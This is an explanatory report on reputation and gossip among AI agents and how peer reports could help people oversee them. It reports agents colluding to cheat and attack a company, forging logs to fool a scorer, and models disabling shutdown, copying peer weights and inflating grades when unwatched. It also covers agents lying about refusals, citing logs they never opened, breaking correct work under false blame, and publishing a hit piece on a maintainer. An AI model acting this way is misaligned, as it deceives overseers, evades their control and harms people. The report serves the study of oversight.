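Agents judge conduct by fixed rules. An agent lowers its rating of any agent it sees taking one of the last two apples in view, and raises its rating of any agent that stands next to such an apple and leaves it. It also lowers its rating of any agent that fires at one in good standing, but not of an agent that fires at one with a bad reputation, much as Simple Standing lets a donor refuse a bad recipient.

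Without reputations, agents collected up to about 67 apples each early in training, but only about 50 later, as they learned to strip the orchard. With reputations, they collected more than 110 at every radius. A wider radius raised the harvest slightly, spread the agents' eating over more of the episode, and made results more consistent between runs. As in RepuNet, most of the gain came from having reputations at all. This is partly because agents are penalized for a bad reputation even when they don't gossip, since the program calculates the reward by averaging everyone's opinions, shared or not.

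When agents shared opinions with everyone, apples were less evenly distributed than with a small radius or no gossip, and agents fired at each other slightly more often. Wu suggests this is because the whole group targets an agent with a bad reputation and keeps removing it from play, so it gets few chances to improve its standing. Local gossip kept most of the benefits without this inequality. If that result carries over to other settings, a public log like ALIGN's may make it too hard for an agent to recover from one bad period or one false accusation.

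### Can agents learn this from scratch?

Wu's agents learn to cooperate, but the designer supplies the rules of judgement and the bonus for a good reputation. Lin and colleagues dropped the bonus. Their learning agent, described in the previous section, is rewarded only with its payoff in the donation game, so it has to learn that helping the right agents brings help later. It also has to learn what to report. After receiving help or a refusal, it sends a number between 0 and 1 about the donor, without being told that 1 means good.

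Learning what to report is difficult because a report affects the sender's payoff only indirectly. It changes the donor's reputation, which changes how others treat the donor and how the donor treats them, and some of this eventually affects the sender. Standard learning algorithms can't identify which report caused a reward that arrives much later. Lin and colleagues' method can trace these effects because it first builds a model of each of the other agents from their public behaviour.

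In the hardest test, one partner always refused to help, and the other helped more when its own reputation and its partner's were both high. The learning agent worked out whom to help and learned to use its reports to keep the second partner's reputation high.

In this test, it reached 99% of the full-cooperation benchmark, but the same agents could meet again. When each pair met only once in each role, its payoff fell to 79%. It still distinguished between good and bad recipients but began sending the same report about everyone. This is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' theory, in which the incentive to report honestly is weak. The language models in ALIGN, however, gave mostly accurate reports under similar conditions, so something other than their payoffs probably kept them honest.

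The experiments so far had a single learner among partners with fixed rules. Lin and colleagues report that an earlier study by Anastassacos and colleagues let a whole group learn with public reputations, but cooperation arose only when the researchers planted agents with fixed strategies or added an extra reward. In all of these experiments, then, learning agents had fixed-strategy partners or an extra reward to help them cooperate.

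### Would the results hold outside these games?

The most obvious doubt about ALIGN is that its agents might be responding to their instructions and not to the gossip itself. The instructions require every witness to pass judgement, ask it to consider whether the donor is trustworthy, and warn donors that the message may affect how others treat them. In the main experiment, they also explained how to check whether a strategy is an equilibrium.

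Zhu and colleagues point out that the instructions never prescribe cooperation and that the agents' stated goal is the same with and without gossip. They also repeated the endless game without the explanation of equilibria. Cooperation then ranged from 46% to 100%, with three models at 100%. They conclude that the explanation isn't critical. That is right for the strongest models, but without it Kimi K2's cooperation fell from 73% to 46% in the donation game and from 70% to 14% in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 stopped cooperating altogether when Zhu and colleagues removed the reflection step.

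The version with unexplained digits better addresses the worry about cues. Donors were still warned that the recipient would broadcast a signal about them, but five of the eight models helped no more than 26% of the time. For those five, the prospect of being reported wasn't enough unless others could be expected to understand the report. The other three helped at least 82% of the time, so the warning alone may explain much of their cooperation.

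RepuNet's designers argue that their results don't depend on one particular prompt, because they found the same pattern in three scenarios. But although the tasks differed, all three scenarios used similar prompts to invite agents to assess each other. We can't learn from either system how often agents would gossip if no step in the program asked them to.

The small size of these experiments is a problem too. An ALIGN agent makes only four decisions as a donor and can read every message anyone has sent. With thousands of agents, the log of messages would no longer fit into a prompt. Zhu and colleagues propose storing it elsewhere and retrieving only the messages about the current partner, which is sensible but untested. Gossip would also be more useful in a larger population, since each agent would know fewer of the others first-hand. RepuNet's small effect could therefore understate how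 much gossip would help among many strangers.

Using a single model in each group probably matters more. Nine copies of the same model are likely to interpret a complaint the same way, which removes much of the disagreement that theorists consider the main threat to indirect reciprocity. Agents that work for different owners will often run on different models, so a refusal that one agent considers justified may look selfish to another. Zhu and colleagues list mixed capabilities among the conditions they have not yet studied.

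Newer models could change the results in either direction. The eight models tested in ALIGN date from 2024 and 2025, and RepuNet's main results come from GPT-4o mini alone, which in ALIGN cooperated even when cooperating made no sense. The best guess, based on the comparison between DeepSeek's two modes, is that stronger models will respond more strongly to whether a reputation benefits them.

Finally, the agents may cooperate because they learned human ideas about reputation from their training text. Zhu and colleagues accept that this may explain part of their results, and suggest studying agents that develop their own conventions. For someone who deploys language models, where the behaviour comes from matters less than whether it is reliable, because the deployed agents will have the same training. But a model that cooperates because a situation resembles stories about gratitude and bad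 reputations may stop when the situation looks different. In ALIGN, o4-mini nearly always helped, but it usually refused when words were replaced with unexplained digits.

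## How could gossip between agents help people oversee them?

Gossip could help in three ways. Agents can avoid or punish a peer based on what they have heard about it, overseers can read what agents say about each other, and agents can send reports directly to an overseer. All three are more useful for deciding which agents to inspect than for proving that an agent did something wrong. They also depend on agents speaking up, and in recent tests some models almost always spoke up while others almost never did.

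Agents can be useful witnesses because they see things a central monitor may miss. If agent B fakes its tests, a monitor that reads B's messages finds only a normal-looking claim that they passed. Agent A, trying to build on B's code, finds that it fails in ways real tests would have caught. A may also be the only one able to check, since the agents have different owners, who have no particular reason to share their logs with each other.

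Agents that compare notes can also spot patterns that no single agent's record shows. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson points out that current monitors read one agent's record at a time. They can therefore miss a harmful job that someone has split into harmless-looking pieces and given to different agents. Doug, the agent that warned Mira about a researcher, recognised the pattern only after reading Mira's summary.

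### Letting agents avoid or punish each other

If agent A tells agent C that agent B faked its results, C can pick another partner without an overseer having to act. For this to change B's behaviour, C must hear the report in time, believe it and have someone else to hire. B must also need future work under the same name. Even then, C's avoiding B does not remove the fake results from A's project.

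Agents also enforce their own standards, which may differ from those of the people responsible for them. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing used an improvised message board to cheat on their tasks together and to attack the company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents on the board pressed each other to keep their promises. One agent tried to delay an experiment that would probably ruin its own task but help the others cheat. Another told it to "please honor commit", and the first agent apparently went ahead with the experiment.

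Peer pressure occasionally discouraged misconduct instead. One agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset from a hacked account. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. So agents can hold each other to a norm, but an overseer who relies on this has to know which norm they are enforcing.

Punishment can also start over a misunderstanding. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a model each had to convert the same program into a different programming language, initially without knowing about the others. The copies quickly assumed that their rivals were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly killed each other's processes. In many of the runs that ended in a truce, the agents worked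 out that their instructions conflicted, cleaned up and asked for a human to intervene. An overseer who saw all three sets of instructions could have resolved the conflict at the start. Letting agents refuse a partner therefore seems safer than letting them punish one, because a refusal is easy to reverse.

### Reading what agents say to each other

Overseers can learn from agents' gossip by reading their messages, even if no agent volunteers a report. To do this, they need access to the messages, a way to find the relevant ones in time, and evidence to check them against.

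Wijk and colleagues had about 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning. They could reconstruct who had given work to whom by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. The messages also revealed that agents had found ways to forge the recorded output of their commands, because the agents announced the technique to each other and posted the code. About 7% of the transcripts contained some forged output, although all the forgeries that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests. Someone who read only the transcripts might have trusted a forged record.

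The investigation began more than two weeks after the attack and took six days at OpenAI's offices and roughly $400,000 worth of computing. The investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript they were reading. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

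Agents may also say very little to each other about misconduct. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, put three AI agents in a team with a scripted fourth member, which announced in the team chat that it had cheated. In 131 of the 140 teams, none of the three posted anything in the chat, and across all the teams only two agents criticised the cheater there. But about 126 of the 420 agents mentioned the cheating in their final report to the user. An overseer who read only the chat would have missed nearly all of the disapproval.

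### Sending reports to an overseer

A report to an overseer can correct the problem most fully, because the overseer can stop B and also have A's project repaired. But A has to notice the problem, be willing to report it and have a way to do so, and the overseer has to read the report, check it and have power over B. If each of these six conditions is met 90% of the time, independently of the others, the problem is corrected in only about 53% of cases.

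*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes monitoring by peer agents, which do ordinary jobs and also look for violations, and by shadow agents, which only watch. Peer agents see more of the work because they take part in it, but they may profit from a rival's removal. Shadow agents don't compete with anyone, but they see only what the platform shows them. The paper argues that the agents' reports needn't always be right, because agents may behave better if they merely think they are more likely to be caught.

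### What is one flag worth?

Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 agents misbehave. A witness observes each agent and flags 80% of those that misbehave, but also 5% of the rest. The witness therefore flags 8 offenders and about 50 honest agents, so only about 14% of the flagged agents have misbehaved.

Suppose a second witness observes the same agents, equally well and independently of the first. Both witnesses flag a given offender 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and a given honest agent 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. On average, they both flag 6.4 offenders and about 2.5 honest agents, so an agent with two flags is an offender about 72% of the time.

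Almost all of the improvement comes from wrongly accusing fewer honest agents. Two witnesses rarely make the same mistake by chance, so the second clears 95% of the honest agents the first accused. If the witnesses tend to make the same mistakes, this advantage quickly disappears. The table shows what happens if the second witness sometimes repeats the first one's verdict and otherwise judges for itself.

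| How often the second witness copies | Offenders with two flags | Honest agents with two flags | Share of double flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |
| 10% of the time | 6.6 | 7.2 | 48% |
| Half the time | 7.2 | 26.0 | 22% |
| Always | 8.0 | 49.5 | 14% |

With only 10% copying, the number of honest agents with two flags nearly triples, and slightly more than half of the agents with two flags are honest. An overseer can't tell this from the reports, because two flags look the same whether or not one witness copied the other.

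Witnesses are independent in the sense that matters here if they wouldn't wrongly accuse the same honest agent. They can still agree when an accusation is true, as two agents that both saw B fake its tests should. Two witnesses might make the same false accusation because one told the other, because both read the same misleading log, or because they run on the same model. Anthropic reports an experiment in which 30 agents running the same model started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their own version of the code exactly the same name. That was harmless, but copies that think this much alike will probably misread a log in the same way too.

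Anderson recommends that monitors run on different models from the agents they watch, ideally from different model families. The same reasoning applies to witnesses, although different models can still accept the same forged record. Witnesses are also more informative before gossip has made their opinions more alike.

An overseer that waits for two flags catches 6.4 offenders instead of 8, and there may be no second witness, since only A worked with B. Acting when either of two independent witnesses raises a flag would catch 9.6 offenders but also accuse about 97 honest agents. Making witnesses more careful improves the accuracy of a single flag more than making them more observant. If they flagged every offender but still accused 5% of honest agents, a single flag would be correct 17% of the time. If they still missed a fifth of offenders but accused only 1% of honest agents, it would be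 correct 45% of the time.

A single flag is still very useful for deciding where to look. The overseer would find 8 of the 10 offenders by inspecting the 58 or so flagged agents, but would have to inspect about 800 agents picked at random to find as many.

The flags could also deter misconduct. Misconduct leads to a flag 75 percentage points more often than good conduct does, well above the 34-point gap that a selfish agent needed in the earlier donation-game example. But as deterrence improves, each flag becomes less reliable, because fewer offenders remain. If only one agent in 1,000 misbehaved, a single flag would be right less than 2% of the time, even though the flags could still be keeping most agents honest.

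### Do agents report misconduct?

The 80% in this example is invented, and real agents can be much better or much worse. In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, each agent had to write a short program that passed five tests, one of which contradicted the instructions, so honest code could not pass all five. The instructions also told each agent that it had already failed three times and should work alone. After all three agents had run their tests, the scripted teammate posted that its own fifth test was wrong too, that it had written in the expected answer, and that "everyone does it".

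About 30% of the agents told the user what the teammate had admitted. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 90–97% of its reports and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 87%, while the other five models did so in 0–20%. The two Claude models account for about 108 of the 126 disclosures, so the other five averaged 6%. If witnesses flagged 6% of offenders and 5% of honest agents, an overseer would learn almost nothing from their flags. Ozer and colleagues didn't measure how often agents accuse an innocent teammate, so the experiment gives only one of the two rates needed to judge how informative a flag is.

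Telling agents that a human auditor would review the chat made little difference. With this notice, 31% reported the teammate, compared with 29% without it. Some agents, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, stayed silent because they submitted their work as soon as their tests passed and never opened the message.

The Claude models also never cheated, whereas the other five usually did. So the best witnesses in this experiment were the agents that least needed oversight, and a team in which every agent ran the same cheating model would have had few witnesses. Ozer and colleagues suggest mixing agents that report readily with agents that cheat readily. Honest messages can also slow the spread of cheating within a team.

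*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) found far more reporting than Ozer and colleagues did. In its tests, a scripted teammate falsifies or hides a result and asks the model to go along, and the model should report the facts to whoever is accountable. The flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed at least 93% of these tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 82% and Kimi K3 94%, although neither reported its teammate more than 20% of the time in Ozer and colleagues' experiment.

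Since these two models took part in both studies, the gap must come largely from the situation. A model asked to join in a deception has to respond, and the tests by Wu, Pappu and colleagues include someone who should be told. The agents in the other experiment had instructions to mind their own work, and nobody asked them for anything. Many of them, including 98% of the DeepSeek agents, had also just cheated, which probably made them reluctant to bring up cheating. The high scores may also overstate how readily agents report other AI agents, because the tests often present the wrongdoer as a human colleague.

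Agents that are willing to report a teammate's misconduct can still miss it if they don't check all the evidence. Wu, Pappu and colleagues had models review the code and test logs of up to 16 teammates, one of which had deleted entries that revealed a forbidden change to the tests. A review counted as a false all-clear if the model missed the deletion and made a claim about every log after opening only some of them. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 never gave a false all-clear with one or four teammates, but they did so in 21% of runs with eight and 74% with 16. In one run, Opus opened four logs and then cited specific entries from a fifth it hadn't opened.

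These failures came from not opening the altered log, not from loyalty to the cheat. Across the main runs and several variations, the leading models reported the deletion all 186 times they opened the log and none of the 138 times they didn't. The amount of work mattered more than the number of colleagues. With 16 pieces of code from only four teammates who were present, the two Claude models still gave false all-clears in about half of runs. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol opened every log in the 16-teammate test. An overseer should therefore ask which logs a witness opened before trusting a clean report.

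### Why did nobody report the Hugging Face attack?

Anderson wrote that there was no current evidence of any agent trying to report or stop the group. Wijk and colleagues used an AI classifier to search for such attempts. Across all of their transcripts, they found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting humans or reporting the activity in some other way, but none did. The classifier may have missed some cases, but reporting was clearly very rare.

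Many agents recognised that the attack was out of scope. One concluded that another agent's activity was malicious and stayed out of it, but didn't alert a human. According to the AI analysis of the few agents that considered reporting to a human, some thought it wasn't their task and others saw no easy way to do it. None of them looked for a way. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if it were a reasonable authority. One agent that saw a private key in the logs called for urgent containment there, so its request to investigate went to the agents under suspicion.

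Another reason, Anderson suggests, is that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group contained few uninvolved agents. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how an uninvolved agent with a reporting tool would behave. It is better evidence that overseers can't count on agents to invent a way of reporting when nobody has given them one.

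A reporting tool may not be enough either. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes tests in which models could contact AI or human monitors to report their own misbehaviour. When the instructions required or rewarded reporting, models contacted the stricter human monitors less often, and almost never contacted the most senior tier. Junior staff received about as many reports as the AI monitor. These models were reporting themselves, so they had more to lose than a witness would. But an agent that helped with the cheating it reports has much the same reason to hold back, and if its reports go to the strictest overseer, that overseer may receive very few.

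Some models also protect each other. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and all of them took steps to protect another model without being told to. They deliberately introduced errors into their answers, disabled shutdown procedures and copied the other model's weights, the numbers that make it work, to outside servers. They did this more often for cooperative peers, in up to 99% of cases. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* lists inflated scores among the methods, so an overseer who asks one model to assess another may get false praise.

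This seems to conflict with the finding that Claude agents reported their teammate nine times out of ten. The models in the peer-preservation study are older, but the stakes also differed, because nothing in the coding experiment suggested that the teammate would be shut down. An agent that sees a teammate take a shortcut might readily report it, but keep quiet if it expects the report to get the teammate shut down. Testing this would require using the same models and the same misconduct, and varying only what happens to the reported agent.

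### What does reporting cost?

False alarms take up an overseer's time. At the rates in the earlier example, an overseer who can inspect only 20 of the 58 flagged agents will find about three of the ten offenders. Rewarding agents for reports could increase the number an overseer has to check. In the mathematical model in *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026), an agent that can't finish a task honestly may cheat or report the problem, and if the reward for reporting is too high, reports displace honest work. Those reports concern the agent's own task, but agents rewarded for reporting on peers would be similarly tempted to report instead of working.

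Reports can also breach confidences. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that AI agents should be able to blow the whistle, and accepts that this means breaking a duty of privacy or secrecy for the public good. For example, A might have to show B's owner confidential code from A's owner's project to prove that the tests never ran. That may be justified if B cheated. But about six in seven single flags in the example point at an honest agent, so most of the disclosures would expose secrets without revealing any cheating.

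Agents that expect peers to report them may hide their misconduct better instead of stopping it. *Fixed or just hidden?* shows how penalties can favour concealed cheating over honest work, depending partly on how likely the monitors are to detect the concealment. B could forge its logs along with its results, show its partners less of its work, or prefer partners that don't report. The overseer would then receive fewer reports, just as if B had reformed.

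The agents in the Hugging Face attack worked for days on ways to forge the record because they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer. The agents seldom mentioned hiding anything from people, but one considered keeping a hacking method off the board, apparently because wider use might lead to a fix.

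Finally, overseers may come to rely on what agents say because it is much quicker to read than logs. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) warns against this. In its experiment, agents made decisions in pairs, and their statements about who was responsible had little to do with how they had compromised.

In the coding experiment, the agents that reported their teammate for cheating had only read its confession, so they were not witnesses in the sense used here. The teammate was a script that posted one message, and there was no faked code for anyone to inspect. An overseer could easily have received matching reports from three Claude agents in the same team, all based on that one message.

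## What can one lying agent do?

One lying agent can make others suspect an honest one, because AI models tend to believe accusations, especially from a source they already trust. The liar may also get the honest agent to accept the blame and ruin its own correct work. It is less clear whether lying benefits the liar, because the experiment that comes closest to measuring this ran every agent in a group on the same model.

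### Five ways to mislead

Suppose again that agent C is choosing a partner and asks agent A, which has worked with agent B. The table lists five ways A could mislead C.

| What A does | Who gains | What would expose it | Why C may believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely accuses B, its rival | A, if it gets the job | B's logs, or a trial job for B | C avoids B and never finds out |
| Falsely praises B, its partner | B, and A through its stake in B | B's work for C | A has seen B's work and C hasn't |
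| Exaggerates its own record | A | Reports from those who received A's work | A knows its own work best |
| Keeps quiet about B's faked tests | B, and A if it took part | Another witness, or a record of what A saw | C hears nothing bad and assumes there is nothing |
| Tells C something true but misleading | Whoever the false impression favours | The facts that A left out | Every statement passes a check |

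C will usually discover false praise by working with B, but someone has to look for the other four. A misleading truth is probably the hardest to catch, because an overseer who checks A's message sentence by sentence will find nothing false. For example, A could tell C that B missed two deadlines, without adding that B was waiting for A's part of the work. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) calls this "pragmatic distortion", and *JANUS* (2026) connects it to research on paltering, in which people use true statements to create a false impression.

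Silence is hard to interpret because an agent that reports nothing may have seen nothing. In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, for example, some agents never opened their teammate's message.

An agent may give false praise only when it thinks nobody is watching. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that some models in the peer-preservation study pretended to grade their peers accurately when they thought humans were monitoring them, and changed the scores when they thought nobody was. An overseer who announces an audit may therefore see only accurate grades.

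### Does it pay to lie about oneself?

An agent can counter gossip about what it did by giving its own flattering account, though that account isn't itself gossip. In ALIGN's donation game, the recipient tells everyone what the donor did. Zhu and colleagues ran an extra test in which the donor could also announce what it had done, truthfully or not. The table compares the results with those of the main experiment, in which donors made no such announcements. An agent's return is its total payoff, with later rounds counting slightly less. Full cooperation gives a return of 15.4.

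| Model | Donors helped | Honest self-reports | Return | Return in main experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 100% | 100% | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| o4-mini | 94% | 97% | 14.6 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 92% | 91% | 14.2 | 15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73% | 88% | 11.3 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 71% | 90% | 11.0 | 9.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 22% | 49% | 3.3 | 11.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15% | 15% | 2.2 | 14.5 |
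| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 36% | 0 | 10.7 |

Llama, Kimi and Qwen agents often lied about refusing to help. Assuming no donor denied having helped, Llama agents lied about every refusal, and Kimi and Qwen agents lied about roughly two thirds of theirs.

One Qwen donor wrote that it expected the recipient to report its refusal truthfully and contradict its lie. But it was the first round and nobody had a record yet, so the donor reasoned that others wouldn't know which message to believe, while refusing would certainly save it one unit. It concluded that the best choice was "to defect and lie about it".

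Zhu and colleagues call this short-sighted because agents running these three models earned much lower returns. The drop is clearest for Llama, whose groups had nearly all cooperated in the main experiment, whereas Qwen's and Kimi's results already varied a lot between runs.

However, these are losses for whole groups. A Qwen agent earned nothing because all the others refused too, and it would have earned even less if it alone had helped. The test therefore shows that a group of liars does badly, but not that a lone liar among honest agents does. Zhu and colleagues' other test doesn't show this either, because its greedy agent refused everyone but never sent a message.

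### How readily do models believe an accusation?

*Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement. It uses Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to identify the players who are secretly wolves. AI agents played 200 seven-player games, from which Yang and colleagues collected 1,224 messages where one player suspected or accused another.

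They then gave 40 versions of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) each game up to one of these messages, as a particular villager had seen it. Each model rated the accuser and the target from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a wolf). After reading the message, it reported how much its opinion of each had changed.

When a wolf directly accused another player, the models became more suspicious of the target, by 0.74 points on average, and less suspicious of the wolf, by 0.34 points. Accusations by villagers had larger effects, of 0.98 and 0.51 points. Merely voicing a suspicion raised suspicion of the target by at most about half as much as a direct accusation.

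When a model already trusted the accuser, the target lost about the same whether the accuser was a villager (0.94) or a wolf (0.96). The model couldn't see who was a wolf, so once it wrongly trusted one, it had no obvious reason to discount that player's accusations. Yang and colleagues treat this as credulity, but the mistake came earlier, when the model trusted the wolf. A liar could exploit this by giving accurate reports until others rely on it, then lying once when it matters.

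Larger models coped better with accusers they already distrusted. When such an accuser was a wolf, models with at most 4 billion parameters still became 0.30 points more suspicious of the target. Those with 30 billion or more became 0.12 points less suspicious of the target and 0.47 points more suspicious of the accuser.

The study tested no model larger than 120 billion parameters and left out the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Yang and colleagues also warn that accusations are unusually prominent in Werewolf, which may exaggerate their effect. On the other hand, Werewolf players know from the rules that some of the others are lying, a warning that agents doing ordinary work don't get.

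More capable models can be gullible too. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, pick the best of four online listings, one of which was a scam, or choose which of four proposed code changes to accept. Another model, which had the right answer, gave them advice. In some runs, it had instructions to steer them away from that answer.

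Without advice, each model solved around 70% of the tasks on average. Malicious advice lowered this by 41 percentage points. The study had only 24 tasks, but the drop appeared in all three types of task. Such advice is close to gossip, since advice about a listing or a code change is partly about the absent seller or programmer.

The models could often identify bad advice. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate the recommended action from −1 to 1, malicious recommendations averaged −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. The models apparently failed because they didn't make this judgement unless asked. A warning that the adviser might be manipulative recovered 18 points, and a system that rated the advice separately from the decision recovered 36. But both measures also made the models ignore good advice, which lowered their scores with an honest adviser by 16 to 17 points.

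C is in a harder position than these models, which could look at the code or the listing, because C may have only A's message. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) found that agents were swayed most by claims they couldn't verify, such as a citation or a credential, and less by forceful wording. Requiring evidence made agents less willing to give in to users who were wrong, but also to users who were right. A more sceptical C might therefore reject true warnings along with false ones.

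Agents sometimes don't check what a peer tells them even when they can. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a lead agent that accepted text a peer had quoted from websites. The lead agent reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the sites.

### What if the accused confesses?

An overseer who hears that B faked its tests will probably ask B about it, but B may confess even if it is innocent. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 365 tasks in which an agent's work was correct but a later message blamed the work for a problem. The agent could see why the work had been done that way, but not the facts it needed to tell whether the accusation was true. It should have left the work alone and asked for those facts.

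Claude Sonnet 5 accepted at least part of the blame in 3.5% of runs and damaged the work in 12.5%. At the other extreme, a small Qwen model accepted blame in 69% of runs, and MiniMax-M2.7 damaged the work in 60%. GPT-5.6 Sol damaged it in 48%. In one case, an infrastructure leader blamed a fault on a website's approved security certificate setting. GPT-5.6 Sol deleted the setting after acknowledging that the site needed it for secure connections and that no replacement certificate existed.

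These accusers spoke directly to the agent rather than gossiping about it, but the results matter for gossip because a false accusation can lead to evidence that seems to support it. If A falsely accuses B, and B apologises and breaks working code while trying to fix it, a later inspector will find both a confession and a real fault. An overseer should save a copy of B's work before telling B about the accusation.

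Mao and colleagues also tried a rule that agents must see new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work. In the two models they tested it on, the rule cut false confessions from 39% to 17% of runs and damage from 42% to 13%. But every accusation in these tests was false, so the results don't show whether the rule would also make agents deny real faults.

### Passing on someone else's lie

An agent can spread a lie without lying itself. When Ash emailed its contacts about an invented emergency, the liar was a researcher pretending to be Ash's owner. Shapira and colleagues explain that a researcher had earlier changed their display name to the owner's in a channel where Ash already distrusted them. Ash noticed that the account number hadn't changed and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, Ash couldn't see that history and accepted the display name as proof that the researcher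 was its owner.

Ash passed on the accusation even though its content should have raised doubts. The accused man's name was "Haman Harasha", which is Hebrew for "Haman the Wicked", the villain who plots to kill the Jews in the Book of Esther. The message accused him of trying to harm the owner and all Jews. The replies that Shapira and colleagues mention came from people, so the case shows an agent spreading a false accusation but doesn't show other agents believing it.

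In another test, a researcher persuaded Ash to co-write a "constitution" for its chat server and keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added a list of banned members, falsely accusing them of offences such as violence or privacy violations. When asked to enforce the bans, Ash removed people from the server, including members of the research team. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked, which gave the researcher a way to reach that agent too.

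Doug and Mira ran on a different model from Ash. A researcher emailed them, claiming to be their real owner, and warned that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rejected the warning, and checked it by asking the account that had supposedly been stolen. An impostor would have given the same reassuring answer, so the agents would probably have rejected a true warning too.

### The attack on a software maintainer

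The best-known reputational attack by an AI agent targeted a human, Scott Shambaugh. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library that people download about 130 million times a month. The project requires every contribution to involve a human who understands the code. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change, and Shambaugh rejected it.

Shambaugh recounts in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that the agent then searched for his past contributions and personal information and published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him. In the post, the agent accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy, and claimed that he felt threatened by AI and was protecting his "little fiefdom".

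The post combined several of the methods in the table. Shambaugh did reject the code because an AI agent wrote it, but the agent left out context that would have explained his decision, invented some details, and presented guesses about his motives as facts. Readers could check the rejection in the project's public records, and this may have made the rest of the post more convincing, including the claim that Shambaugh felt insecure, which no record could confirm or disprove.

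The agent may not have acted alone. Its operator later came forward anonymously and, in a statement quoted on The Shamblog, denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. The operator described the project as a "social experiment" and said they usually sent the agent replies of five to ten words. The agent's personality file contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it, but no instruction to attack anyone.

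Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. His evidence includes the agent's activity log, in which the post appeared eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of work that continued day and night. The log shows that an agent was running, but not what its instructions were. The operator can't be verified and had reasons to play down their role.

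Either way, a damaging post about a named person took almost no effort to produce. The agent later apologised but left the attack online, and the operator kept the agent running for six days after the post. Shambaugh was unusually well prepared because he already knew how such agents worked and had time to publish a rebuttal, which he thinks has limited the damage so far.

The case provides little evidence about whether agents attack each other in this way, or believe such attacks. Shambaugh worries that an employer's chatbot might find the post and call him a prejudiced hypocrite. He reports on The Shamblog that he asked several chatbots to research the affair and many of them broke off the conversation, which he attributes to their safety filters. Two commenters on his blog suggest that people had filled the agent's pages with a string of text that makes Claude refuse to continue.

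The harm depends partly on the target being human. Shambaugh has one name, which future employers will search for, while an operator can delete an agent and start another. He contrasts the attack with an article about it in the technology magazine Ars Technica, whose reporter had used AI and published invented quotes attributed to him. The magazine admitted the error and the reporter apologised because both had reputations to protect, but nobody could put that kind of pressure on MJ Rathbun.

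### Lies, errors and inventions

The Qwen donor and the Ars Technica reporter both published something false, but they called for different remedies. The donor lied, since it knew that it had refused and planned to claim otherwise. Better information would not have helped, so the remedy is to make lying less rewarding, for instance by comparing the donor's claim with the recipient's and treating the donor worse if its claim turns out to be false. An overseer can also avoid relying on an agent for reports about its competitors.

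An honest error differs from a lie because the agent had evidence and misread it. If A misreads a log and wrongly accuses B, A needs clearer logs and an easy way to withdraw the accusation. Punishing A as a liar could teach careful witnesses to keep quiet whenever they aren't completely sure.

An AI model invented the plausible quotes in Ars Technica, apparently without detecting that they were false. The threat of punishment can't deter a model from a falsehood it doesn't detect, and asking whether it is sure may only produce another confident answer. The remedy is to require a source for every claim and have someone else open that source before the report goes out. These checks would have caught both the quotes and Claude Opus 5.5's citations from a log it had never opened.

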